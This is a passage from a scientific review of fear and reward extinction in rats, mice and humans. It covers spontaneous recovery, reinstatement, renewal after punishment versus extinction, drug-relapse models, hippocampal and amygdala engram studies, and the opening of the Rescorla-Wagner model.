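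Neither account readily explains why recovery is stronger when extinction follows soon after training. Inhibition that fades at a fixed rate should fade equally whether extinction came soon or late. If time is a context, training shortly before extinction resembles training in the same room as extinction (the AAB design), which usually gives weaker renewal, so recovery should be weaker too. A third possibility is that animals weight each experience by how recent it is. Suppose the weight is one divided by the number of days since the experience. An animal that was trained 3 days ago and had extinction 2 days ago gives training 40 percent of the total weight. If it was trained 11 days ago instead, training gets only about 15 percent. As more time passes after extinction, the two experiences become closer in relative age, and the older one regains influence.

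Paskewitz and colleagues propose an experiment that could help show whether fear returns because inhibition fades or because the passage of time changes the context. Experimenters would extinguish rats' fear of a tone in one room, then test them in that room or another, immediately or after a delay. In a made-up example, the tone still excites fear with a strength of 6 after extinction, and the extinction room inhibits it with a strength of 6. An immediate test gives no fear in the extinction room and a fear of 6 in the other room. A delay that halves the room's inhibition raises fear to 3 in the extinction room but leaves it at 6 in the other room, where that inhibition was already absent. If fear returns because the temporal context has changed, the delay should increase fear in the other room too, unless the rats are already as frightened as they can be.

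Paskewitz and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction. If the delay increased fear only in the extinction room, that would strongly support their account. If it increased fear in both rooms, they could still attribute the increase to the fading of inhibition specific to the tone, which they already have to add to their account to explain the experiments with two signals. Brooks's reminders are harder for them to explain, because a reminder should do little to restore inhibition that has faded.

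Recovery with time also occurs after punishment, so a complete explanation will have to cover more than missing shocks or missing food.

### Shocks without the tone

Pavlov had noticed that food alone hastened the return of an extinguished response. In 1975 Rescorla and Heth demonstrated this effect, called reinstatement, with fear. Bouton describes the usual procedure. Rats first hear a tone paired with shock, then hear it alone until it no longer frightens them. They then receive a few shocks without the tone, often in a separate session. When they hear the tone again, often a day later, they fear it again. A comparison group goes through the same steps without the extra shocks and shows less fear.

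The extra shocks might revive the whole memory of being shocked, or leave the rats more fearful in general, so that the tone becomes frightening again wherever they hear it. The rats might instead learn that one particular room is dangerous, and treat the tone differently there.

Experimenters can test this by varying where the shocks happen. They can give two groups of rats the same number of extra shocks on the same day, one in the room where the rats will later hear the tone and the other in a different room. A general revival of the memory should affect both groups equally, since both received the shocks equally recently. In repeated experiments, Bouton's laboratory found that fear of the tone returned only in rats that had received the shocks in the test room.

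His laboratory also measured the rats' fear of the room separately, and the more they feared it, the more their fear of the tone returned. A brief state of alarm is unlikely to explain this, because the test came a day later and Pavlov's unrelated interruptions restored a response for only a few minutes.

Bouton reports that fear of the room adds to fear of a signal much more readily when the signal has undergone extinction than when it has not. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that a rat already a little afraid of its surroundings freezes more at any sound, regardless of what it remembers about the tone. Bouton attributes the difference to the tone's ambiguity after extinction, which leads the rat to take the tone as a signal for shock when the room is dangerous.

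The model by Paskewitz and colleagues offers a simpler explanation. Extra shocks remove the inhibition that the room acquired during extinction, and may turn the room into a signal for shock. The model adds the effects of the room and the tone, so it predicts that shocks in another room will not reinstate fear of the tone, as Bouton found. It explains his comparison between signals less well, because the added fear should also increase the response to a signal that never underwent extinction, unless fear of that signal is already at its maximum.

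Reinstatement also occurs after counterconditioning, in which an experimenter first pairs a tone with shock and later with food, so that the rat starts to treat the tone as a signal for food. Further shocks bring back the old fear, again only if the rat receives them in the test room. Extinguished lever pressing may also be reinstated if the rat gets the reward without having to earn it, partly because of what it has learned about the room.

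Work by Westbrook and colleagues in 2002 complicates the rule that the shocks must occur in the test room. During extinction, a rat hears the tone many times in one room and can come to associate the two. If it later receives shocks in that room, it learns to fear the room and may also come to fear the tone through this association. Fear can then return when the rat hears the tone somewhere else. This still depends on learning about a room, because the shocks have to happen where extinction took place. Bouton thought this mechanism needed more research, but it implies that after exposure therapy, a frightening event in the place where a patient overcame a fear might bring the fear back in other places too.

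## Punished lever pressing compared with extinguished lever pressing

Punishment gives the animal a reason to stop pressing the lever, while extinction only withholds the reward. If punishment also removed more of what the animal had learned, punished pressing should return less readily than extinguished pressing. The evidence on this goes back to experiments from the early 1940s.

### Estes and the return of punished pressing

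The American psychologist William Estes published his experiments on punishment as a monograph in 1944. He was reacting to Edward Thorndike, who held that rewards directly strengthen a response while punishments only make behaviour more variable. In *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, Estes (1967) recalled that the evidence for this view came almost entirely from very mild punishments, usually just an indication that a response was wrong. He wanted to know whether electric shock would affect behaviour as strongly and reliably as food does.

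Rats that received shocks for pressing a lever soon pressed much less. Stronger shocks and longer periods of punishment reduced pressing further and for longer. Estes began to think that punishment was the reverse of reward and weakened the response directly, but he changed his mind because of what happened after the shocks ended.

In one experiment, rats pressed a lever for food that became available every four minutes. A control group and one punished group had an hour of this training, and a second punished group had five hours. The food then stopped for all the rats. During the first 40 minutes without food, the punished groups received a shock for every press. On each of the next four days, all the rats had an hour with the lever, without food or shock. The control rats pressed less each day, as rats in extinction usually do, but the punished rats began to press more. The punished group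 with one hour of training rose back to the control group's level, and the punished group with five hours rose above it.

If the shocks had only sped up extinction, the punished rats' rate of pressing should have kept falling and stayed below the controls'. Estes concluded that punishment involves a separate process with its own time course. The punished group that overtook the controls is the weaker evidence for this, because it had five times as much training and might have pressed more than the controls even without punishment. The other punished group had trained for exactly as long as the controls.

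Estes suspected that much of the suppression was fear of the surroundings. He and B. F. Skinner had shown in 1941 that a signal for unavoidable shock suppresses whatever a rat is doing, and the lever and the box might have become such signals. To test this, he punished two groups for ten minutes, then left one group in the box for two hours with the levers removed so that its fear of the box could extinguish. When he put the levers back, this group's pressing recovered much faster than the other's. Shocks delivered regardless of what the rats did also suppressed pressing, which declined and recovered in a broadly similar way.

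Nathan Azrin and William Holz proposed another explanation in 1966. Estes's rats had been shocked only after the food stopped, so the shocks could have become a signal that pressing no longer produced food. Without that signal, the rats would have had reason to press again once the shocks ended. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (2022) reports a test of this idea with three groups of rats. All of them earned food in the first phase and none afterwards, but the groups differed in when they were shocked for pressing.

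| Group | Phase 1, food | Phase 2, no food | Phase 3, no food | Phase 4, no food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |
| Second | Shock | No shock | Shock | No shock |
| Third | No shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |

The first two groups had received shocks while they were earning food, so they had no reason to treat shock as a sign that food was unavailable. The third group went through the same sequence as Estes's rats, and only this group showed any evidence that shock had become such a sign. All the other changes in pressing seemed to come from the unpleasant shocks starting or stopping.

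Neither explanation requires punishment to destroy what the rat learned about food. By 1967 Estes thought that fear suppresses pressing by weakening the hunger that drives it. In his view, the rat still associates the lever with food, but while it is afraid it isn't motivated enough to press.

### Punishment in one room and a test in another

Estes looked for recovery in the same kind of box where he had given the shocks. Bouton and Schepers (2015) tested whether a punished response would also return when the room changed. They trained rats to press a lever for food in room A, then moved them to room B. Pressing still earned food there but occasionally also brought a brief shock, and the rats soon pressed much less. The rats pressed more in A than in B when they were later tested in both rooms. In a further experiment, pressing also returned in a neutral third room.

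Rats that were afraid of room B would behave in the same way. To separate the effect of punishment from this fear, experimenters use a yoked control, in which each punished rat is paired with a yoked rat. The yoked rat is kept in the same kind of room and gets a shock whenever its partner earns one, regardless of what the yoked rat is doing. If fear of the room were responsible, the yoked rats should press less too. But according to *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, yoked shocks had no effect on pressing for food in room B in Bouton and Schepers's experiments.

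This seems to contradict Estes, who found that shocks unrelated to pressing did suppress it. Timing may explain the difference. The same review describes work by Bolles and colleagues in which fear of the surroundings developed during the first session of punishment. Learning about the response itself emerged only towards the end of that session and was fully apparent in the next. In a later experiment with two levers, rats at first froze when either lever came out, although only one led to shock. Over further sessions they froze less, and they pressed the punished lever less and the safe one more. Estes punished his rats for only ten minutes before testing the effect of time in the box, so he may have measured mostly the early fear.

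Bouton and Schepers also ran an experiment in which both rooms had the same history of reward and punishment. Each rat learned two responses, one that earned food in room A and another that earned food in room B. The experimenters then punished each response in the other room. In the test, each response returned only in the room where it had earned food.

The general effect of a room cannot explain this result, just as it could not explain the results of the experiments that swapped extinguished signals between rooms. The rats had learned to withhold a particular response in a particular place. Todd found the same pattern after extinction in 2013. Bouton and his co-workers argue that the room directly inhibits the response in both cases. If the room acted as an occasion setter, its effect should have carried over to the other response, which had similar training.

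### Shock and missing food side by side

Bouton and Schepers had shown that punished pressing returns, but not whether it returns as strongly as extinguished pressing. Broomer and Bouton (2022) compared the two directly, keeping the training and tests as similar as they could.

Their first experiment used 32 male rats, because their laboratory's earlier punishment work had used females. One set of chambers had striped walls and an anise smell, and the other had blue circles and a coconut smell. The rats pressed a lever for six daily half-hour sessions in room A, where pellets became available every 30 seconds on average. They spent equal time in room B without a lever, so both rooms were familiar.

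The rats then had four sessions with the lever in room B. For 12 punished rats, pressing earned pellets as before, but about every 90 seconds a press could also bring a half-second shock of 0.5 milliamps. Another 12 rats, each yoked to a punished rat, also kept earning pellets. The last 8 had ordinary extinction. On the final day, each rat spent ten minutes with the lever in each room, without pellets or shocks. The experimenters varied which room came first.

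The yoked rats pressed less at first, but by the fourth session they had returned to about their end-of-training rate. This fits the idea that early fear fades while a punished rat keeps learning about its own response. Pressing fell faster at first in the extinguished rats, but by the later sessions the punished rats pressed less. Broomer and Bouton suggest that the change of room contributed to this early drop in the extinguished rats. Room B was more like room A for the punished rats because they could still earn pellets there.

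In the test, both the punished and the extinguished rats pressed more in room A than in room B. The two groups did not differ detectably in either room and showed renewal effects of similar size. The yoked rats pressed equally in both rooms. The deeper suppression that punishment had produced in room B therefore did not noticeably limit the return of pressing in room A.

The second experiment tested whether pressing recovered with time. Sixteen rats went through training and then punishment or extinction in one room. The experimenters excluded one punished rat that had pressed an unusual amount throughout the shocks. The rest spent seven days in their home cages, then returned to the chamber for half an hour with the lever but no pellets or shocks. Both groups pressed more in the first minute of this test than in the last minute before the break, again by a similar amount.

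In the first experiment, the rats had also shown signs of recovery overnight between sessions in room B. The punished rats recovered more than the extinguished rats at first and less later on. But the punished rats could still earn pellets during those sessions, which may have encouraged them to start pressing. The difference disappeared when both groups were given the same test.

Groups of about 8 to 12 rats are too small to rule out a modest difference between punishment and extinction. But a large advantage for punishment should have been visible, and there was no sign of one in either experiment. The same laboratory had obtained a similar result with omission training, a third way of suppressing a response, in which pressing cancels a pellet that would otherwise have arrived. Rey and colleagues found in 2020 that renewal was equal after omission training and extinction.

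### Why pressing came back slowly when the food did

Broomer and Bouton's third experiment did find a difference. Another 16 rats had training followed by punishment or extinction in a single room, and the experimenters again excluded one punished rat for pressing too much. For the next three days, pressing earned pellets on the original training schedule, without shocks.

The extinguished rats showed the usual rapid reacquisition. The punished rats relearned no faster than they had first learned, and no slower.

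Broomer and Bouton attribute this result to context, although it looks like the strongest evidence that a penalty removes more than a missing reward does. They treat recent pellets as part of the context, along with the walls and smells. A rat in extinction learns to hold back when no pellets are arriving. When pellets return, the rat is back in the situation where it learned to press, so relearning amounts to ABA renewal. A punished rat learns to hold back while pellets are still available, so retraining changes its context less and more of its restraint carries over.

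Experiments without shocks support this interpretation. Woods and Bouton found in 2007 that rats relearn more slowly if they earn an occasional pellet during extinction or receive some free ones. Those rats had no punishment that could have weakened their memory but, like punished rats, they learned to press less while still getting some food. Rey and colleagues also found that free pellets during the test revived pressing more after extinction than after omission training, in which the rats had kept receiving food.

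The main rival explanation is that punishment suppresses pressing more strongly than extinction does. The punished rats did press less by the end of the shocks. *Action selection performance of a reconfigurable basal ganglia inspired model* notes in its summary of the animal research that reacquisition is slower after longer extinction, so slow reacquisition could be a sign of strong suppression.

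But deeper suppression should also have reduced renewal. Suppose that training drives pressing with a strength of 10, and that leaving room B removes 40 percent of any suppression learned there. Extinction with a strength of 10 falls to 6, which leaves 4 units of pressing in room A. Punishment with a strength of 15 falls to 9, which leaves only 1. The rats showed about the same renewal after both. To keep the rival explanation, one would have to add that suppression from punishment depends more on the room where it was learned than suppression from extinction does, by just enough to offset its greater strength, and that it also depends more on the time when it was learned.

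The context explanation also has a weakness. A rat that has almost stopped pressing earns few pellets, so the last sessions of punishment must have resembled extinction in this respect. Broomer and Bouton acknowledge that the rats earned pellets mainly early in punishment. Their account therefore requires either that the rats learned most of their restraint in that early period, or that the availability of pellets matters even when the rat seldom earns one.

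The end of the shocks is also a change of context, which should have helped the punished rats resume pressing. Estes had considered a similar explanation for recovery in his own experiments, but rejected it because stronger shocks should then have led to more recovery, but they led to less.

The punished rats may also have relearned slowly simply because they hardly touched the lever, which gave them few chances to discover that the shocks were over. Rats in this experiment got pellets only by pressing, so an extinguished rat that still pressed occasionally would soon have earned one. Slow relearning could then reflect a lack of information more than the strength of the suppression or the similarity of the context. Retraining punished rats in a different room would help separate these explanations, because they should relearn quickly there if their restraint is tied to the room where they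 were shocked. Experiments with drugs have come close to this test.

### Punished drug taking

Addiction researchers took up punishment because extinction is a poor model of how people give up drugs. Most people who stop using a drug do so while it is still available, because of the harm it does them, and rarely because it has stopped having an effect. In 2013 Nathan Marchant and colleagues introduced a version of ABA renewal that reflects this. Rats pressed a lever for alcohol in room A, then continued in room B, where some of the presses that delivered alcohol also brought a shock, and they cut down sharply. PsyPost's *Rats like humans return to drinking once punishment is removed* (2013) reported that they relapsed to alcohol seeking immediately when they returned to room A. Shocks at random times in room B, unrelated to pressing, had not reduced their alcohol taking.

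In experiments of this kind, researchers switch off the shocks during the tests in both rooms and define relapse as more pressing in A than in B. The end of punishment therefore doesn't explain relapse by itself, although the headline suggests that it does. Neither test provides any drug, so the tests measure how hard a rat tries to get it.

Pelloux, Hoots and colleagues extended the procedure to cocaine in *Context-induced relapse to cocaine seeking after punishment-imposed abstinence*. In their first experiment, 14 rats could press for infusions in room A for six hours a day over 12 days. They then had eight days in room B, the first without shocks. From the second day, half of the presses that delivered cocaine also delivered a shock for 8 of the rats, while the other 6 received the same shocks whether or not they pressed. The experimenters raised the shock by 0.1 milliamps a day until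 it reached 0.7.

The punished rats took less and less cocaine as the shocks grew stronger, while the yoked rats did not. In hour-long tests without cocaine or shocks, the punished rats pressed more in room A than in room B, but the yoked rats did not. The statistical support for this contrast is weaker than for the suppression. When Pelloux and colleagues tested directly whether the room affected the punished rats more than the yoked rats, the difference was not significant, which is unsurprising with so few animals.

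After these tests, the rats could earn cocaine in room A again for six days, and they quickly went back to taking it. The context explanation predicts this, because the rats had been shocked in a different room. The result counts against the idea that punishment leaves a reluctance that slows relearning everywhere. But this evidence is only suggestive, because cocaine may restore a habit faster than grain pellets do, and the rats had already spent an hour pressing in room A without being shocked. A second round of punishment in room B then suppressed cocaine taking again.

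The timing of the shocks also makes drug experiments hard to compare with the work on food. In the cocaine experiment, each shock a punished rat received accompanied an infusion. *Examining the predictive validity of alcohol-seeking following punishment-imposed abstinence in mice* describes a similar procedure with alcohol, in which every second rewarded press brought a shock. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues point out that an animal feels a shock at once, but the effect of a drug lasts longer, and a food pellet has to be fetched and eaten. The shock can therefore come to signal a reward, which makes it less unpleasant. Broomer and Bouton avoided much of this problem by putting shocks and pellets on separate schedules.

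Broomer and Bouton conclude that when people give up a drug because of its consequences, a single lapse might do less to restart the habit than it would after extinction, because they have practised abstaining while the drug was available. But they also conclude that a change of surroundings can still bring about relapse, and that punishment may be no better than extinction at preventing this.

### Stronger and longer punishment

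Broomer and Bouton used one intensity of shock for four sessions, and they caution that their results may depend on those settings. Much harsher punishment can produce suppression that appears permanent. In a review of punishment research, Solomon (1964) described how punishing a rewarded habit had effects ranging from a brief pause with full recovery to complete suppression with no observed recovery, depending largely on the intensity of the punishment.

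Estes had the same problem with his first theory, which attributed suppression to fear. Fear should fade once the shocks end, but in some cases a long period of severe punishment seemed to postpone recovery indefinitely. He therefore added a second process, in which the rat learns to withdraw from the lever and this new habit competes with pressing. He later doubted this explanation, because punishment usually suppresses a response far faster than rats learn to perform an action that avoids shock. In his experiments, rats that had more training on an intermittent food schedule before being punished resisted punishment better, much as extra training strengthens renewal after extinction.

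More frequent shocks do not always have more lasting effects. In one experiment, rats received a shock of 0.6 milliamps after every press, or after every second, fourth or eighth press, and all of them eventually stopped pressing. In a test two weeks later, some of the rats that still did not press had been shocked after only every eighth press. Punishing every press was more effective than punishing some presses only when the shocks were short.

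As with extinction, a lasting failure to respond does not prove erasure. A rat that never presses cannot find out that the shocks have stopped, so its memory could stay hidden while it stays in that room. A better test would punish groups of rats in room B at several intensities, including one strong enough to prevent recovery there, and then return them all to room A. Neither Broomer and Bouton nor Pelloux and colleagues compared intensities in this way. In the cocaine experiment, shocks of up to 0.7 milliamps over a week did not prevent relapse in room A.

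## Evidence from the brain that the first memory survives

Behaviour alone can't show how much of the first memory survives extinction, because a weakened memory and an intact but partly suppressed one can produce the same amount of freezing. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine the memory in the brain. For more than a decade, they have been able to mark the cells that were active while an animal learned and control those cells later.

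Most of this work concerns three regions. The amygdala, a small cluster of cells deep in each side of the brain, stores the association between a signal and a shock. The hippocampus represents the surroundings. The medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, learns about safety and can suppress fear by reducing activity in the amygdala. Gomes, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting individual differences of fear and cognitive learning and extinction*, describe roughly these roles, but add that they fit fear learning better than other kinds. When the outcome is a reward, amygdala activity increases during extinction.

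### Silencing a region

If the hippocampus represents the room, silencing it should make a change of room harder to notice and so weaken renewal. Hassell, Arellano Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear*, cite several studies in which temporarily silencing the hippocampus reduced the renewal of fear outside the extinction room. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* describes a similar result for drug seeking. Rats that had stopped pressing for cocaine in room B pressed less than usual on their return to room A if experimenters had silenced either the upper or the lower part of the hippocampus. These results show that renewal depends on the hippocampus, but they don't show how much of the first memory remained, because a rat that stays calm with a silenced hippocampus could still have all of it.

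The nucleus reuniens, a small area in the middle of the brain, helps to coordinate the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. When experimenters silence it, rats freeze again to an extinguished tone, even in the room where extinction took place and without a reminder shock. Because silencing the region brings the fear back, the fear must have survived extinction, with an active process suppressing it.

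The silencing drug might also change how the rat feels, and a new internal state can itself cause renewal, as it did in the rats that lost their fear on a tranquilizer. *Prefrontal projections to the thalamic nucleus reuniens mediate fear extinction* reports an experiment that addresses this. Rats received the drug before both extinction and the later test, so their internal state matched, and they still froze more than the controls. The experiment is imperfect, since the drug also interfered with extinction while it was happening.

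Hassell and colleagues used this effect to test what kind of memory returns. Just before pairing a tone with shock, they infused the upper hippocampus with a drug that blocks a receptor needed for learning. In a first experiment with 13 rats, the drug greatly reduced later fear of the room where they had been shocked but left fear of the tone intact. They then gave 37 rats the pairings, with or without the drug, followed by extinction in another room. Silencing the nucleus reuniens made the rats with a normal memory of the shock room freeze to the tone again. It did not do this in rats that had never formed that memory, even though they had learned to fear the tone just as well. Whether ordinary renewal also depends on a memory of the shock room is still unknown.

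The forms of return don't all depend on the same brain circuit. In *Reversible Inactivation of the Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis Prevents Reinstatement*, Goode, Kim and Maren (2015) found that silencing this region, which is closely connected to the amygdala, stopped an extra shock from reinstating fear but didn't affect renewal. *Posterior parietal cortex mediates fear renewal in a novel context* reports that mice need part of the parietal cortex for renewal in an unfamiliar room but not in the original one. A treatment that prevents one form of return may therefore leave the memory able to return in another way.

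### Marking the cells that learned

Silencing a whole brain region affects every memory that depends on it. To target a single memory, experimenters mark the cells that were active while it formed. Hassell and colleagues did this in rats with two engineered viruses, which make any strongly active cell produce an artificial receptor. A drug in the rats' food, doxycycline, blocks this. They removed the drug shortly before fear conditioning and restored it straight afterwards, so that only cells active around that time acquired the receptor. Days later, they could switch those cells on by injecting a second drug that acts on the receptor.

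The rats learned to fear a tone in room A, then went through extinction in room B. Before the test in room B, 7 rats received the activating drug and 9 received an inactive injection. The drugged rats froze more than the others during the tones (p = 0.036). They froze no more than the others in the ten minutes before the first tone, so the drug had not simply made them more fearful in general.

These cells were in the hippocampus, where the earlier experiment had found the memory of the room but not the memory of the tone. Switching them on may therefore have had the same effect as returning the rats to room A, while the association between tone and shock survived elsewhere, most likely in the amygdala. The experiment had a third group of 8 rats, whose cells were marked while they were in room A without shocks, but these rats never learned to fear the tone, so they had no fear to recover.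 A more useful comparison would have been rats that had learned the fear but whose cells were marked in a harmless third room.

Hassell and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment in 28 rats, marking the cells that were active while the rats were remembering extinction. Switching on those cells reduced the fear that silencing the nucleus reuniens would otherwise have brought back (p = 0.03).

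Lacagnina, Brockway and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct hippocampal engrams control extinction and relapse of fear memory*, had already used light to turn both sets of marked cells on and off. The cells were in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, and the mice feared a place rather than a tone.

| Cells | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Active during fear learning | Fear increased | Less spontaneous recovery |
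| Active during extinction | Fear fell, and spontaneous recovery did not occur | Fear increased after extinction |

The right-hand column is the stronger evidence. Fear returned less over time when the original fear cells were switched off, so natural recovery depended partly on them. If extinction had erased their contribution, switching them off should have made no difference. NIMH's *Brain Processes Underlying the Extinction and Reactivation of Fear Memories*, an account of the work by the US agency that funded it, adds that the fear cells were more active than the extinction cells during spontaneous recovery. The stimulation result is weaker because stimulating cells can produce behaviour that would never occur naturally, so freezing under stimulation doesn't prove that those cells cause ordinary relapse.

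How the fear cells stop firing is less clear. Lacagnina and colleagues suggest that the extinction cells suppress them. *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* proposes that the prefrontal cortex might inhibit the fear cells directly during extinction, and that the extinction cells appear only because the mouse now perceives the place as a new, safe situation. The fear memory survives under both explanations.

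Prefrontal cells are similarly divided when animals press for food. *Mechanistic Resolution Required to Mediate Operant Learned Behaviors* describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which rats worked for pellets and some then had two days of extinction. Inactivating the prefrontal cells associated with working for pellets impaired the rats' memory of doing so, and inactivating the cells associated with extinction impaired their memory of extinction. Silencing the whole region had no effect, presumably because the two effects cancelled out. Earlier studies did find effects from silencing the whole region, so results of that kind need to be read with caution.

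Observations without any intervention mostly fit this picture. Zuniga, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Extinction training suppresses activity of fear memory ensembles across the hippocampus*, gave 12 mice three shocks in a chamber and marked the cells that were active. Half the mice then spent five minutes a day in the chamber for ten days without shocks. In the final test, fewer of the marked cells became active again in these mice than in the others. The total number of active cells did not differ, so extinction had changed which cells responded. But Zuniga and colleagues detected no such reduction in ventral CA1, an area in the lower hippocampus. Hassell and colleagues note that connections from the lower hippocampus to the prefrontal cortex drive renewal. Part of the route by which fear returns may therefore stay active throughout extinction, although the group was too small to rule out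 a modest reduction.

### Recordings from people

Researchers cannot mark cells this way in people, but some patients with severe epilepsy have electrodes placed in their brains for medical reasons. In *Representational dynamics during extinction of fear memories in the human brain*, Pacheco-Estefan, Bouyeure and colleagues (2025) recorded from 49 of these patients during a learning task.

The patients saw pictures of a hair dryer, a fan and a toaster. In the first phase, two of the three pictures were followed half the time by a loud scream and a frightened face. In the second phase, one of those two became safe, and in the third phase there were no screams. Each picture appeared over a short background video, and the videos' theme, such as snowy landscapes, changed with each phase. The themes served as the contexts in an ABC design.

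The researchers measured context specificity, or how much more similar brain activity was for two showings of the same video than for two different videos. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, this difference appeared about a second after the picture came on during extinction, but not at that point in the first phase. For the temporal cortex, which processes images, they calculated how closely activity in the final test resembled activity during fear learning, then subtracted its resemblance to activity during extinction. A positive score meant that the fear pattern had come back more strongly than the extinction pattern.

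Patients with higher context specificity during extinction later had scores tilted further towards the fear pattern for the picture that had become safe (a correlation of 0.57, p = 0.024), as the animal work on renewal would predict. In a separate analysis, patients rated the same picture as safer on trials where the extinction pattern was stronger.

The first correlation comes from only 16 patients, because few had electrodes in both regions. The correlation for the always-safe picture was 0.40, which is not obviously different with so few people, though Pacheco-Estefan and colleagues stress that the effect held only for the picture whose meaning had changed. There was no correlation with the pattern in the amygdala. In the final test, the patients did not rate the extinguished picture as significantly more threatening than the always-safe one, so the study links prefrontal activity to the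 return of a brain pattern more than to the return of fear. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

The same group has since reported a related result from brain scans of volunteers who received shocks. In *Distinct representational properties of cues and contexts shape fear and reversal learning* (Bouyeure, Pacheco-Estefan and colleagues, 2026), some signals stopped predicting shock while others started to. Context specificity in the prefrontal cortex during this switch predicted how much fear returned afterwards. This analysis was also exploratory, but its result is consistent with the earlier one, which came from a different method.

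### Different circuits after punishment

Punished pressing returns about as strongly as extinguished pressing when the room changes, but experiments on rats trained to take drugs show that the brain suppresses the two in partly different ways. In the table, A is the room where the rats learned to press for the drug and B is the room where they stopped.

| Treatment | After extinction in B | After punishment in B |
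|---|---|---|
| Silencing the basolateral amygdala (cocaine) | Less pressing in A, no change in B | More pressing in A and in B |
| Silencing the central amygdala (cocaine) | Less pressing in A, no change in B | No change in A, more pressing in B |
| Silencing the lateral hypothalamus (alcohol) | Less pressing in A | Less pressing in A |
| Blocking dopamine in the nucleus accumbens (alcohol) | Less pressing in A | Less pressing in A |

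Pelloux, Minier-Toribio and colleagues (2018) reported the cocaine results in *Opposite Effects of Basolateral Amygdala Inactivation on Context-Induced Relapse to Cocaine Seeking*. They gave both groups identical training in room A, so differences in how the rats learned to take cocaine can't explain the contrast. There is evidence of shared circuits for nicotine as well as alcohol. In *Role of anterior insula cortex in context-induced relapse of nicotine-seeking*, inhibiting the anterior insula reduced the return of nicotine seeking after both treatments.

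Silencing the basolateral amygdala, which learns what signals are worth, may have opposite effects in extinguished and punished rats because punished rats have learned two things there. An extinguished rat has associated the room and the lever with cocaine, so silencing the region removes part of what drives it to press. A punished rat has also associated pressing with shock, and silencing the region removes that restraint. In support of this, *Differential roles of the prefrontal cortical subregions and basolateral amygdala* reports that rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala kept seeking cocaine despite shocks. They sought more of it than before the shocks began, which a loss of fear alone does not explain.

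If this account is right, some of the restraint the punished rats learned in room B must still have been limiting their pressing when they relapsed in room A, because they pressed more there when the experimenters silenced the basolateral amygdala. The strength of a relapse after punishment would then underestimate the strength of the surviving habit.

### Evidence that extinction also erases

The experiments so far show that fear cells can still produce fear, but they don't show that extinction leaves those cells unchanged. The most direct evidence of erasure comes from synapses, the connections between brain cells. When a rat learns to fear a tone, the synapses that carry sound signals into the amygdala grow stronger. In 2007 Sukwoo Choi's laboratory in Seoul reported that extinction reversed this strengthening, as measured in slices of rat brain. Synapses weaken by removing some of their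 receptors, and a substance that prevents this removal impaired extinction when the experimenters put it into the amygdala of living rats. So extinction seems to undo some of the original change in these synapses.

Renewal still occurs after ordinary extinction, so a weakened synapse cannot mean that the memory is lost. *Memory Trace for Fear Extinction* proposes that when an animal hears the tone outside the extinction room, signals about the sound and the place reach the amygdala together, which strengthens both inputs and reactivates cells that took part in the original fear learning. On this view, renewal is a quick form of learning that needs no further shock because enough of the first memory remains, in the amygdala or elsewhere, to guide it.

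Gene activity provides weaker evidence. Zuniga and colleagues found that the marked fear cells of mice that had undergone extinction had substantially different patterns of active genes from those of mice that had not. The cells may have changed permanently, but the researchers collected the tissue half an hour after a final test in which one group had been more afraid than the other, so the difference could partly reflect the cells' recent activity. They also pooled the tissue from each group, which makes it hard to tell an effect of extinction from differences between individual mice.

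The strongest evidence for erasure comes from very young rats. In 2007, Jee Hyun Kim and Rick Richardson reported that rats which learned a fear and then had it extinguished at about 16 days old showed neither renewal nor reinstatement, while rats a week older showed both. However, young rats are poor at learning about places. If they didn't associate extinction with a particular room, the absence of renewal could mean that the fear was suppressed in every room rather than erased.

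An experiment on adult mice, which are old enough to tell rooms apart, is harder to explain in this way. A mesh of molecules called a perineuronal net forms around some cells in the amygdala during the period when extinction starts to become reversible. In 2009 Nadine Gogolla and colleagues used an enzyme to dissolve these nets in adult mice. Fear that the mice learned afterwards did not return after extinction, either in a different room or with time. The simplest interpretation is that the nets protect fear memories and that extinction can erase a memory formed without them, though the enzyme might also have changed how the mice stored the fear to begin with.

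The claim that extinction is "not erasure" should therefore mean only that, in a normal adult animal, enough of the first learning survives to produce the response again without a new pairing of signal and shock. This is compatible with weakened synapses in the amygdala, altered cells in the hippocampus, and even the complete loss of some parts of the memory. It also does not specify how much survives. An intact memory of the shock room and a weak memory of the tone might together produce as much freezing as intact memories of both. No experiment has yet followed the same synapses from conditioning through extinction to renewal to find out which of these an animal has.

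## Three models of why suppression depends on context

An extinguished response can return after a change of room, a delay or a few extra shocks. Researchers have tried to explain all of these effects with a single account of learning, and three such accounts have been especially influential. In the first, the extinction room becomes a safety signal that cancels fear of the tone. In the second, the room helps the animal retrieve one of two memories. In the third, the animal infers that its situation has changed and starts a separate record for the new situation.

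### Extinction as complete unlearning

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published their model in 1972. It gives each cue a strength, which is positive if the cue signals shock and negative if it signals that an expected shock won't come. The rat's prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by the same formula:

change in strength = learning rate × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

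The outcome is 1 when a shock comes and 0 when it doesn't, and the learning rate is a small fixed number. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. A fully expected shock produces no error, so the rat learns nothing from it. This explains blocking, in which a rat that has learned that a tone predicts shock learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because it already expects the shock.

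Suppose the tone is the only cue and the learning rate is 0.25. The first shock raises the tone's strength from 0 to 0.25, the second raises it to about 0.44, and enough pairings bring it close to 1. In extinction, each tone without a shock removes a quarter of the remaining strength, leaving 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on. After 20 tones, less than 0.01 is left. A change of room can't bring the fear back, because this version of the model doesn't include the room, and neither can a delay.

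Paskewitz and colleagues point out that the original 1972 paper included a cue for the room, and that the model behaves very differently when this cue is included. Critics often judge the model's account of extinction without it.

### The room as a safety signal

Suppose that training in room A leaves the tone at 0.8 and the room at 0.2, so that together they predict a full shock. The tone is stronger because the rat also spends time in the room between tones, when no shocks come. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rest of the example leaves out time in a room without the tone and gives every cue the same learning rate.

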